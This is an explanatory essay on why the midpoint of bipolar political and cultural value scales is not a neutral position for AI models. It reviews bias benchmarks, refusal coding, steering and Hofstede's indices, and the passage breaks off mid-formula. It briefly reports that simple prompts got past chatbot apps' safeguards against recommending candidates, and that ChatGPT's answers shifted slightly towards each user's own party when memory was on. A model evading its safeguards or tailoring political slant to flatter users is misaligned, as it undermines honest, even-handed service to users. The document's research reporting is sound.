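# Why the midpoint of a bipolar value scale is not a neutral position for AI

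## Bipolar value scales and the assumption that the middle takes no side

A bipolar value scale is a line between two opposed values, such as individualism and collectivism or the political left and right, on which a person or an AI system receives one score. The ends of the line are its poles, and the numerical middle, which researchers often write as zero, is its midpoint. Psychologists and pollsters have placed people on such scales for about a century. In recent years, researchers and companies have begun to do the same with language models, the AI systems that produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of this work aims to find out whether a model leans towards one political side.

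A model that scores well to one side of zero may be called "left-leaning", for example. A model that scores close to zero is usually called "neutral" or "unbiased", which implies that it has no position on the scale. This description relies on the neutral-midpoint assumption, which is that a score at the midpoint shows the respondent takes no stance. If the assumption is true, developers can adjust a model until its score approaches zero without choosing any values on behalf of its users.

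### Building a scale

The idea of a neutral middle dates back to the beginnings of attitude measurement. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed arranging the opinions on an issue along a base line, from most strongly in favour to most strongly against. He expected a "neutral zone representing indifferent attitudes" somewhere between the extremes. This was a zone rather than a point, and he took the people in it to be indifferent, feeling no pull towards either pole. *Two components in bipolar scales* (Peabody, 1962) describes a form shared by various psychological measures, in which answer categories run in two directions from a neutral point and the researcher sums or averages several answers into a composite score.

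The researcher chooses the poles, then writes the items and gives each answer option a number. An item is a single question, statement or task whose answer counts towards the score. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how opinions change, describes the five-point Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and is usually numbered from −2 to +2, with "neutral" at 0. The European Social Survey often uses an eleven-point scale from 0 to 10, with 5 in the middle, for instance to ask whether European unification has gone too far or should go further. Forced-choice scales leave out the middle option, so respondents must choose a side on every item.

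Starnini and colleagues point out that any bounded numerical scale has a mathematical middle, whether or not the designer gave that middle a meaning. On a film rating from 1 to 10 stars, the exact middle is 5.5, which nobody can choose, though many people may treat 5 as the middle.

Most items in opinion research are bipolar. *Finding Patterns of Meaning* (Cuerno, Galaz-García and colleagues, 2026) classed 70% of the public-opinion variables in the American National Election Studies and 81.4% of those in the General Social Survey, two long-running American surveys, as bipolar. According to research the paper draws on, people answer such items in two steps, first picking a side and then deciding how strongly they support it. The paper also notes that there is usually no standard way to turn answer words into numbers. For example, a researcher who codes "agree" as +1 and "strongly agree" as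 +2 has decided that strong agreement counts double.

Before averaging, the researcher has to give every item a direction, because agreement with one statement may point to collectivism and agreement with the next to individualism. Let *a* be the numerical answer to an item, and let *k* be +1 if agreement points to the positive pole and −1 if it points to the negative pole. The score is then the average of *k* × *a* over all items. Suppose that individualism is the negative pole and collectivism the positive one, and that a chatbot responds to five invented items:

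| Item | Agreement points to | Chatbot's answer | Coded answer | Reader's rating of a free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should care for ageing parents at home, even at a cost to their careers. | Collectivism | Agree (+1) | +1 | +1 |
| High earners should keep most of what they earn. | Individualism | Agree (+1) | −1 | −1 |
| Schools should teach children to trust their own judgement. | Individualism | Strongly agree (+2) | −2 | −1 |
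| A work team should share any bonus equally. | Collectivism | Strongly agree (+2) | +2 | +2 |
| Adults should consult their family before they move abroad. | Collectivism | Neither (0) | 0 | 0 |

The coded answers add up to 0, so the chatbot's average score is 0, the midpoint. For the last column, the chatbot instead replies in its own words, and a reader rates each reply from −2 to +2. The reader finds the reply about schools less one-sided than "strongly agree". These ratings add up to 1, so the same chatbot now scores 1/5, or +0.2.

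### Questionnaires and judges

Researchers use both procedures on AI systems. In the questionnaire procedure, they give a model a test written for people. Rozado gave three popular political tests to a range of language models, ten times each, then normalised and averaged the results into one economic and one social score per model. The chat models scored left of centre on average. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, mostly scored closer to the centre.

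The other approach is to let the model write freely and then have people or another model rate the text. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Westwood, Messing and Lelkes surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found a significant left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models. But human raters are slow and expensive, and a growing number of projects rely on an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

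PoliticsBench is a test of that kind. It takes a model through twenty role-play scenarios, each with four stages, on subjects such as a union drive at work or police cameras in the neighbourhood. Three AI judges mark every reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits count as left, including egalitarianism and collective responsibility, and five as right, including respect for tradition and individual responsibility. A mark of 10 becomes 0 and a mark of 20 becomes +10. Each trait has a weight, positive for the left and negative for the right. Khetan and Khetan make the weights sum to zero so that the scale favours neither side. The final score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

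In their worked example, a mark of 17 for egalitarianism becomes 7, and with a weight of 1.125 it adds 7.875 points on the left. A mark of 8 for individual responsibility becomes −2, and with a weight of −0.875 it adds 1.75 points, also on the left, because a low mark on a right-wing trait counts as left-wing. The ten contributions sum to about +21.9.

Khetan and Khetan also checked where their judges put the middle by having them score a clearly left-leaning text, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text +15.5. They conclude that current AI judges do not place political neutrality exactly at the centre. Part of the offset may come from the weights. The scale treats "nuanced pragmatism", which covers the habit of balancing competing values, as a left trait and "moral certainty" as a right one.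 A text with full marks for pragmatism, none for certainty and 10 for everything else would score +18.75 without favouring any policy.

Researchers can also give an AI judge a definition of neutrality along with its task. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia with Wikipedia, asked language models to rate articles from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The prompt defined the middle of that scale by listing eight marks of a neutral article, including that it presents all significant viewpoints in proportion and avoids taking sides. A questionnaire score has no such definition, and it is zero whenever the coded answers cancel out.

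### The assumption in use

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Political Compass, an online test with an economic and a social axis, in more than 30 languages. The test offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. A classifier matches each reply to the closest of the four answers. The score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one, with negative values for the left or libertarian side and positive values for the right or authoritarian side. A single answer therefore cannot score zero, but the average over the 62 statements in each language can.

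For a DeepSeek model, that average was −0.03 in Spanish, −1.10 in English, −2.49 in Portuguese and +2.62 in Zulu. Nadeem and colleagues describe several languages as showing "clear deviations from neutrality". For more than half of the languages, the 95% confidence interval includes zero (in Spanish it runs from −0.97 to +0.86), which they interpret as weaker or uncertain bias. Zero here means both that leftward and rightward answers cancel and that there is no bias.

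The caption of one of the study's charts disclaims any normative interpretation, and the chart does not need one to describe how answers vary between languages. The second half of the study is harder to read as pure description, because it treats zero as a target. It tests a steering method, which alters a model's internal activations while the model writes, and defines success as a fall in the absolute distance from zero. Steering moved the Portuguese average right to −0.78 and the Zulu average left to +0.90. Each shift was about 1.7 points, and the two count as equal reductions in bias.

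The wording of PoliticsBench changed in a similar way. In the abstract of its first version, from March 2026, PoliticsBench set out to explore the values behind chatbots' "deviations from unbiased standards", and the only numerical standard in the scoring was the zero between left and right. The June version no longer has the phrase, and it reports a score of +15.5 for the balanced text.

Companies that publish rankings of AI models openly equate the middle with neutrality. Trakkr, which runs the commercial tracker *Political bias in AI*, plots models on a map and tells readers that "the closer to the middle, the more neutral it reads". Below the map it lists six models from nearest the centre to furthest out, with Gemini first at 0.00 under the label "Center". The figures rest on 4,392 answers to 61 questions, according to the dataset record (Trakkr, 2026), and another model, which the company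 calls neutral, classified each answer by direction and strength. Trakkr also asks the models which way they lean, and it scores a model that deflects every such question as claiming neutrality. The company calls the project descriptive and does not say which political position is correct. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a post by the AI testing software maker Promptfoo, finds all popular models left of centre on a seven-point scale and names Claude Opus 4 and Grok as the "closest to neutral".

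### The argument behind the assumption

The step from "middle" to "neutral" usually goes without argument. Written out in full, the reasoning might run as follows:

Premise 1: The midpoint is a fixed point of the dimension.

Premise 2: A score at the midpoint shows that the respondent holds no position.

Premise 3: To favour neither pole is to favour nothing.

Conclusion: A developer who aims for the midpoint makes no value choice.

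Premise 1 treats the midpoint somewhat like the equator, which is in the same place whoever draws the map. The Political Compass website comes close to this view. It attributes the test's appeal to its "universality" and considers the test applicable to all democracies, and another page mentions a few critics who would rather have it follow "prevailing political winds". If the premise holds, the zero does not depend on the reference population (the people, parties or countries whose answers determine the middle) or on item location (the point on the dimension at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree with an item). Nor does it move with the Overton window, the range of policies that the public of a given place and time regards as acceptable.

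Premise 2 infers the respondent's condition from a number. The inference fits Thurstone's indifferent person well, but other respondents can get the same number, and the premise has to exclude them or explain them away. Some are ambivalent and feel strongly pulled towards both poles. Others are moderates, who hold a definite view that lies between the views at the poles. AI systems may also score near the midpoint because their answers barely respond to the content of the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that this often explains the near-zero scores of the smallest models.

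Premise 3 is about what an answer favours, whatever the respondent's state of mind. It assumes that the two poles cover everything an answer could favour. It also assumes that the midpoint coincides with the baseline, the state of affairs against which one judges whether an act helps or hinders a side. Some mathematical models of opinion change include this second assumption. In what Starnini and colleagues call directional updating, a message from the positive side raises the listener's opinion, a message from the negative side lowers it, and a message at zero leaves it unchanged. In models of assimilation, by contrast, listeners move towards whatever message they receive, so a message at zero moves a listener at −6 towards the centre.

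Part of the argument's appeal comes from everyday scales. *What is a Bipolar Scale*, from the market-research publisher Quirk's, defines such a scale as one with two negative end points and an ideal in the middle, such as "too spicy/too bland."

Symmetry is a better reason for choosing the midpoint. A conservative and a progressive may disagree about which pole should carry the plus sign. Reversing the scale turns every score *s* into −*s* and leaves only zero unchanged, so they can agree on where zero is without resolving that disagreement. Zero also minimizes the larger of the two distances to the poles. On a scale from −10 to +10, it lies 10 points from each, whereas a model at −3 is 13 points from the right-hand pole. This matters to a developer with customers on both sides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants people across the political spectrum to see the model as fair and trustworthy.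 That aim makes a midpoint tempting, though it does not require one.

The midpoint also appeals because there is no agreed alternative. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines. Engineers can compute a model's distance from zero, compare it between releases and reduce it, and using this measure would let them avoid deciding whose values a system with users in dozens of countries should have. It can still be unclear what the number means. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks whether a future model in the perfect middle of a well-calibrated political compass would be neutral, or biased towards "neoliberal centrism".

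## What a score in the middle can mean

Respondents can also score zero, and so test premise 2, without being indifferent, ambivalent or moderate. They may side firmly with one pole on some subjects and with the opposite pole on the rest, so that their answers cancel in the average. Some refuse to answer, and the researcher records each refusal as zero. Others answer at random or follow a rule based only on the questionnaire's layout, such as always choosing the first option.

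### Six respondents, one average

Suppose a questionnaire has one collectivist and one individualist statement on each of five subjects, ten items in all. On the care of parents, the collectivist statement is "Adult children owe their parents care, whatever it costs them", and the individualist one is "Adults should build their own lives, whatever their parents need." Coded answers again run from −2 to +2, with positive numbers indicating collectivism. Each cell below holds a respondent's coded answers on one subject, with the collectivist statement first. The six respondents are invented, and each averages exactly zero.

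| Respondent | Parents | Work | Schooling | Money | Moving away | Spread | Refusals | Answers repeated on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ambivalent | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | 2.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Cancelling | +2, +2 | +2, +2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 10 |
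| Refusing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Random | +2, −1 | 0, +1 | −2, +1 | +1, −2 | −1, +1 | 1.34 | 0 | about 2 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten coded answers, which measures how far they typically lie from their mean. It separates the indifferent respondent from the ambivalent one, who strongly agrees with both statements on every subject, and from the moderate, who mildly rejects both because each goes too far. But the ambivalent respondent's spread (2.00) is close to the cancelling respondent's (1.79), so the researcher has to look at the pattern of answers to tell them apart. The ambivalent respondent's two answers offset each other within every subject, while the cancelling respondent's answers offset each other only between subjects, because this respondent is firmly collectivist about parents and work and firmly individualist about schooling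 and money.

The indifferent and the refusing respondents have identical coded answers, so a researcher can't tell them apart without a record of refusals. Repeating the questionnaire exposes the random respondent, but averaging the repeats hides it. If all five answers are equally likely, a random respondent has a one-in-five chance of giving the same answer to an item twice. The mean of ten random answers has a standard deviation of √(2/10), or about 0.45, which falls to about 0.03 when the mean is taken over 300 such runs. Extra runs normally make a measurement more trustworthy, but here they bring the average closer to zero for a respondent who may never have read the questions.

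A respondent who marks "strongly agree" on everything gets +2 and −2 on each subject, the same row as the ambivalent respondent, including the spread and the repeated answers. The researcher can tell them apart by negating each statement. The ambivalent respondent should then switch to "strongly disagree", while the habitual agreer keeps agreeing.

Respondents in the example are easier to tell apart because they answer two questions on each subject. On a single item that runs from "family first" to "own life first", the indifferent, ambivalent and moderate respondents would all mark the middle, and no statistic computed from that item could distinguish them. Published scores often come with less information than the table. Without the refusal rate and the answers to individual questions, a reader can't tell which of the six rows fits a score such as Trakkr's 0.00 for Gemini.

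### What people mean by the middle answer

Survey researchers met the problem long before anyone tested a chatbot. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, review some of their findings. Raaijmakers and colleagues (2000) studied adolescents and found that they used the middle category both for a middling degree of agreement and for being undecided. According to Tourangeau, Smith and Rasinski (1997), some people may choose it because they are reluctant to disclose their attitude. Goldberg (1981), who worked on personality questionnaires, identified four routes to the middle:

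- neither the description nor its opposite suits the person;
- the respondent lacks the information to judge;
- the wording is unclear;
- the person's behaviour varies too much between situations.

Only the first of Goldberg's routes resembles neutrality.

The middle category is still useful on some topics. Wachter and colleagues report that Johns (2005) found it improves validity where many respondents are likely to have truly neutral attitudes, but impairs it on polarising topics. Political tests for AI systems consist largely of polarising topics, since those are the ones on which people worry about bias.

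In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed one remedy, which is to split a bipolar item into two questions. Respondents first rate what is good about something while ignoring the bad, then rate what is bad while ignoring the good. Let *P* be the strength of the positive rating and *N* the strength of the negative one. The usual bipolar score corresponds to *P* − *N*. Kaplan's measure of ambivalence is (*P* + *N*) − |*P* − *N*|, which equals twice the smaller of the two ratings. If both ratings run from 0 to 3, a person who gives 0 and 0 and a person who gives 3 and 3 both have a bipolar score of 0, but the first has an ambivalence of 0 and the second has an ambivalence of 6.

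Cacioppo and Berntson (1994) gave this separation a theoretical basis. In their model, positive and negative evaluation are distinct processes, so an attitude is a point on a plane with one axis for each. When one rises as the other falls, a single bipolar scale describes the attitude well enough. But the two can also rise together, fall together or change independently. The midpoint of a bipolar scale therefore corresponds to a diagonal on the plane, which runs from people with no feelings about the matter to people with equally intense positive and negative feelings.

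The same difficulty affects values that researchers usually treat as opposites. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) reviewed decades of research on individualism and collectivism and analysed the two as separate dimensions. If they were opposite ends of one line, a group that was higher on one would have to be lower on the other by the same amount. European Americans were, overall, more individualistic and less collectivistic than other groups, but they were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Korean respondents and no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos. A country, person or chatbot can therefore be high on both dimensions or low on both, and a single line puts both cases at its midpoint. For example, a chatbot that regularly urges users to honour family duties and to think for themselves would score the same as one that encourages neither.

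One reasonable defence of the single line is that two values may be separate in general and still conflict in a particular decision, as when a person with an ailing father gets a job offer abroad. A bipolar item can measure which value prevails in such a conflict, but not how much weight either one has. A score of zero also doesn't indicate whether the respondent found the conflict hard or trivial.

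Opposing answers that cancel out are a familiar problem in research on voters. Broockman argued in a 2016 article on political representation that a score averaged over many issues mostly reflects how consistently a citizen sides with one camp, and is a poor guide to how extreme that citizen's views are. A voter who wants the government to run all health insurance and to deport every undocumented immigrant would score near the centre, although few people would call either view moderate.

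Researchers dispute how many people in the middle are like this. Fowler, Hill and colleagues replied in *Moderates* (2023) that many Americans who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers hold genuine views in the middle of the liberal-conservative dimension. They based this on a model of the pattern of answers across issues, so even their case for genuine moderates relies on more than an average score.

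### Models that decline to answer

Refusals are a bigger problem in tests of language models, because many developers train their models to avoid political endorsements. Wachter and colleagues designed their study with this in mind. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social questions, from state-funded healthcare to school prayer, and had six models reply in free text. Two were ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model from Meta, and the other four were American-liberal and American-conservative versions that the team trained from each. A separate language model then sorted every reply into one of four grades of agreement or disagreement, or into "prefer not to answer". The team left out a middle category, partly because of Johns's findings.

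The analysis used statistical models that give some items more weight than others. It first estimated how readily a language model avoids a question, then which way it leans when it does answer. ChatGPT avoided a clear stance in 92.55% of cases, while its liberal version did so in only 0.42% and its conservative version in 1.66%. The small Llama avoided a clear stance in 55.02% of cases, compared with 3.54% for its liberal version and 12.56% for its conservative version.

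A model's average score depends on how the researcher counts such refusals. Suppose a model refuses 92.55% of the items and gives the most left-wing answer to the rest. If each refusal counts as zero, its average on a scale from −2 to +2 is 0.0745 × −2, or about −0.15, which most readers would take for near-perfect balance. If the researcher drops the refusals, the average is −2. Neither average describes the model well on its own, but −2 reported with the refusal rate does.

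Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are far less biased than earlier studies claimed. Their results support the narrower claim that forced answers exaggerate how often a model takes sides. But the study had no middle category, so a reply that carefully weighed both sides would naturally have been classed as "prefer not to answer". The 92.55% figure may therefore combine flat refusals with balanced discussions, which a user would experience differently. The team also describes the work as a pilot study, and both base models it used are several generations old.

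A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 suggests how much a refusal can conceal. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the research and design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races. In their consumer apps, both ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend a candidate. A researcher who counted refusals as zero would have placed both apps at the midpoint.

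Convovo then asked the question through the models' developer APIs and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. They chose the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

The studio's head, the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, also ran 30 races with web search switched off. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok refused in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. If a Democrat scores −1, a Republican +1 and a refusal 0, Grok averages −0.10, close to the centre. Without the refusals, it averages −1.00, the left end of the scale, based on three answers. Parikh infers that GPT's preference is already in the model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while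 GPT chose Democrats*, every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so hidden instructions may have influenced its answers.

OpenAI objected that the test required a recommendation through a developer interface, whereas the ChatGPT app, which most people use, declines to give one. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same picks. OpenAI's objection is relevant to what a typical user will read. But it does not defend premise 2, because a model that favours one party in 97% of forced choices has a tendency that can't be seen in its refusals.

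Because the test forced a choice, the 97% shows how consistent the model's tilt is, but not how strong. A model that tilts very slightly towards the Democrat in every race would pick the Democrat every time, just as a committed partisan would. Tam (2026) suggests in *The Neutral Mask* that the left lean many studies report may also be partly an artefact of format, since political questionnaires do not let a model reply that there are arguments on both sides. Tam did not give her own model a forced-choice test, so this is a plausible explanation, not a finding.

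### Answers without content

Some language models also answer at random or according to the format of the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the 62 propositions of the Political Compass to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. For each model, the researchers sampled 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer labels and other details. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision and for several assigned political roles.

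They also reversed the order of the answer options, the order of the labels (A, B, C, D), or both. This matters because a model may favour whichever option comes first. In the standard order, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it would look distinctly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the propositions. Averaged over the four arrangements, the same model scores zero on both axes, as does a model that guesses randomly or favours a particular letter. However, a model that agrees with every proposition regardless of content, wherever the word "agree" appears among the options, can still score away from the centre after averaging.

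This design makes scores away from zero more credible because it removes several trivial explanations for them. It also makes scores at zero harder to interpret, because the effects behind those explanations now average out to zero.

To find out which near-zero models were moderate, the researchers examined individual answers. They computed how often a model's most probable answer was one of the two strong options, and how often it fell on the side they were testing for. For a model with no assigned role, that side was the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models. A model whose answers don't depend on the propositions would score 0.50 on both measures.

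The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scores near the origin, even though it chooses a strong option on 79% of the economic items when it has no assigned role. Its answers fall on the tested side about half of the time on both axes, and this hardly changes when the researchers tell it to play a left-wing libertarian, a right-wing authoritarian or any of the other roles. A real moderate should give milder answers and change them when asked to play a radical. The larger models do respond to content. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved from −2.73 on the economic axis to +6.94 as an advocate of laissez-faire and to −7.42 as a Marxist.

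A score can also move towards the centre because the answers become milder, which is mostly what happened with the largest Gemma model. With no assigned role, it gave strong answers to 61% of the economic items and 57% of the social ones, and about 70% of its answers on each axis were on the libertarian-left side. When the researchers asked it to be a centrist, the strong answers dropped to 21% and 26%, but the share on the libertarian-left side stayed at 71% on the social axis and fell only to 64% on the economic one. Milder answers bring the average closer to zero even if none of them changes sides, so a developer who looks only at the distance from zero could mistake this for a change of view.

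*Navigating the digital spectrum* covers two families of open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Its findings about tiny models may not carry over to the systems behind commercial chatbots, which few people would suspect of guessing. Still, a model tested with this design has to respond to the propositions with some consistency to score far from zero, whereas it can score close to zero without doing so.

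### Cancelling inside a model and between its users

Tam looked for cancelling in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than between the items of a questionnaire. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a classifier that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by the activations they cause in Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier gave her an axis with Republican text on the positive side and Democratic text on the negative side. She then gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of the model, one from before and one from after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

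The earlier version often continued in a partisan voice. It completed "Medicare for All would" with the claim that it would be a disaster for the American people. The assistant version described the proposal instead, and it kept to balanced or descriptive text on the political prompts. The standard deviation of the scores on Tam's axis fell from 0.235 to 0.07. (The classifier comes from the assistant version, so Tam does not treat the earlier version's scores as partisan positions.)

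The assistant's scores, however, averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text took no side. Tam traced 68% of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. A smaller part came from individual components of the activations. On a typical prompt, about 34 components moved the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 moved it towards the Democratic side by 0.191, leaving a net shift of 0.041 towards the Republican side.

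Tam's own analysis gives little support for reading these opposing pushes as strong ambivalence in the model. The pushes nearly cancel, but they may not have much to do with opinions. She had identified five components that clearly encode policy content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns, and all five were inactive on all 84 prompts. The largest contributor to the remainder encodes a formal style with numbered points, which Republicans in the collection used more often.

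Her stronger evidence concerns what remains in the model after training. When she artificially added the policy components on a smaller set of prompts, the earlier version shifted towards the corresponding rhetoric, while the assistant kept writing balanced text. In previous work, though, amplifying the whole partisan axis had made the assistant reverse its stances. Tam calls its neutrality functional, because the partisan structure remains in the model and something could reactivate it. This can be true without the model having a hidden position. A model has to represent the language of both parties to summarise either of them fairly, and a person can imitate two politicians without supporting either. The study also covers only one model. Still, it counts against simply inferring from balanced output that a model has no partisan structure, and premise 2 depends on something like that inference.

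Slants can also cancel between users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an audit of 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. In the last days before the midterms, the participants asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on.

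With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. This effect is small, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But in a sample with as many Democrats as Republicans, shifts of the same size towards each user's own side would cancel out, so an auditor who reported only the overall mean would find no effect of memory.

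The evidence for this pattern is still fragile. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a repeat with 167 users about a week after the vote. Memory again changed ChatGPT's answers by more than they vary from one run to the next. The answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.07). Both analyses are preliminary. In the repeat, ChatGPT also named the candidate who better matched a user's priorities more often than before, in 34 of 616 answers. Most of these answers favoured Democrats, and memory had no substantial effect on them.

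### What better design can settle

A defender of the midpoint can reply, with good reason, that most of these troubles are faults of particular tests and that researchers know how to fix them. Wachter and colleagues separate refusals from answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates direction from intensity and uses role-playing to check whether a model responds to content at all. CITP asks every question twice under each setting to compare the effect of memory with ordinary variation, and it knows each participant's politics, so it can look for opposite shifts. Kaplan's pair of questions could distinguish an ambivalent model from an indifferent one, though a researcher would have to check that the model really answers them separately. These methods are ordinary, but they take work, since a single set of 300 configurations on the Political Compass requires 18,600 answers from one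 model in one role.

Suppose a model passes all these checks but still scores zero. It rarely refuses, its answers are stable and depend on the content of the questions, and it does not swing from one pole to the other between subjects. The model could still be either indifferent or moderate. To find out which, a researcher could offer it three policies, one from each pole and a compromise between them. An indifferent model would have no reason to prefer the compromise, whereas a moderate one would choose it repeatedly and might defend it against both of the others. A consistent preference for the compromise would be evidence that the score of zero reflects a position.

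The defender may also drop the claim about the respondent's condition and argue only that, whatever lies behind the zero, the model does not push its users in either direction on the whole. This version of premise 2 is weaker and easier to defend, and it may be the relevant one for someone worried about a model's net influence on an election. But it describes a total that no individual user encounters. People ask about one subject at a time, and anyone who asks the cancelling respondent about schooling will get a firmly individualist answer.

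## How the reference population sets the middle

A model that passed all of these checks would still only be near the middle of one scale, and somebody has to decide where that scale's zero goes. Premise 1 treats the zero as fixed. One way to test this is to keep a respondent's answers the same and change the population they are compared with.

Suppose a respondent scores 55 on an individualism scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean more individualism. To find out how unusual that is, researchers often convert it to a standard score:

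*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *x* is the respondent's score, and the mean and standard deviation come from the reference population. A *z* of 0 is exactly average, and a *z* of +1 is one standard deviation above average. The table compares the respondent with three invented populations, each with a standard deviation of 10. The percentages assume that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

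| Population mean | Respondent's score | *z* | Share of the population that scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 55 | 55 | 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55 | +2.0 | 98% |

The same answers score this person as a collectivist relative to the first population and a strong individualist relative to the last. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 would halve each *z* but wouldn't change its sign.

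Psychologists call such scores norm-referenced because they locate a person relative to other people. The publisher of an IQ test, for example, sets the average of a calibration sample to 100, and people understand that a score of 100 still represents a particular level of intelligence.

### The midpoint, the mean and the halfway point

A scale can have several middles. The numerical midpoint depends only on the scale's end points, so on a scale from 0 to 100 it is 50 however people answer. The mean and median answers depend on who is in the population. Researchers can also use the point halfway between two groups, such as two parties or two countries, which depends on the groups they choose.

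The middle of a value scale can shift widely depending on which countries are used to set it and how it is calculated. The best-known individualism scores come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who collected the original data around 1970. In a table of these scores from the exchange organisation AFS-USA, the United States has 91 and Guatemala 6. The average across the table's countries and regions is about 43, and the median is lower. *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) places the Arabic-speaking region in the middle of the list, at rank 26–27 of 53, and its score is 38. The midpoint between the United States and Taiwan (17) is 54, while the midpoint between the United States and Great Britain (89) is 90.

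India's score of 48 is slightly collectivist compared with the numerical midpoint, slightly individualist compared with the mean, more clearly individualist compared with the median, and collectivist compared with the halfway point between the United States and Taiwan.

### An index built on IBM employees

Hofstede's data were more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. In *The concept of culture*, he recalls that he first tried to analyse the answers across individuals, and after a long struggle found that they made much more sense when he compared countries' mean answers. His index therefore describes differences between national averages.

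A scale built from country averages does not describe individuals, because answers that go together across countries may not go together across people. For example, countries where employees care little about job security on average might also be where they care a lot about free time. But within any one of those countries, the people who want free time may also be the ones who want security.

Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* is a questionnaire that lets other researchers measure his dimensions. Its conditions of use rule out comparing individuals or studying a single country on its own. Researchers may compare only matched samples, groups that are alike in every measurable respect except their culture.

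IBM employees in the same occupations met that requirement fairly well, but they were an unusual group to represent humanity. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, describe them as mostly highly educated, well-paid, male white-collar workers. Some of the samples were also very small. The score for the Arabic-speaking region, which is the median of the whole ranking, rests on 141 employees from seven countries.

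Changing the sample can change a country's score. In 2023, the consultancy that publishes the current country scores replaced its individualism scores, largely on the basis of a study by Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017), *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, which surveyed 52,974 people in 56 countries. The American score fell significantly. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* gives two possible reasons. One is that inequality has risen in the United States relative to countries such as the Netherlands or Sweden. The other is that the IBM sample was mostly white, while the new sample reflected the ethnic groups in the census. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the new sample would have moved the United States towards the collectivist end even if no American's values had changed.

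The same page describes 50 as the "mid-level" of the scale and labels countries below it collectivist and those above it individualist. It also warns that a country's score is meaningless without comparison, since a country at 43 is individualist next to one at 28 and collectivist next to one at 64. The warning is sounder than the labels, and it implies that 50 does not separate two kinds of culture.

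The ends of the scale are the extremes of the countries researchers measured first, so its midpoint depends on those countries too. LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* notes that a country can score above 100 if researchers added it after fixing the formula. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) offers modified figures for researchers who want every score between 0 and 100.

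### The constant in the formula

The 2013 version of the Values Survey Module measures individualism with four questions about an ideal job. Respondents rate the importance of having time for their personal life, secure employment, interesting work, and a job that family and friends respect. The answers run from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Researchers average each answer over the whole sample and calculate:

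individualism = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (family respect − interesting work) + *C*

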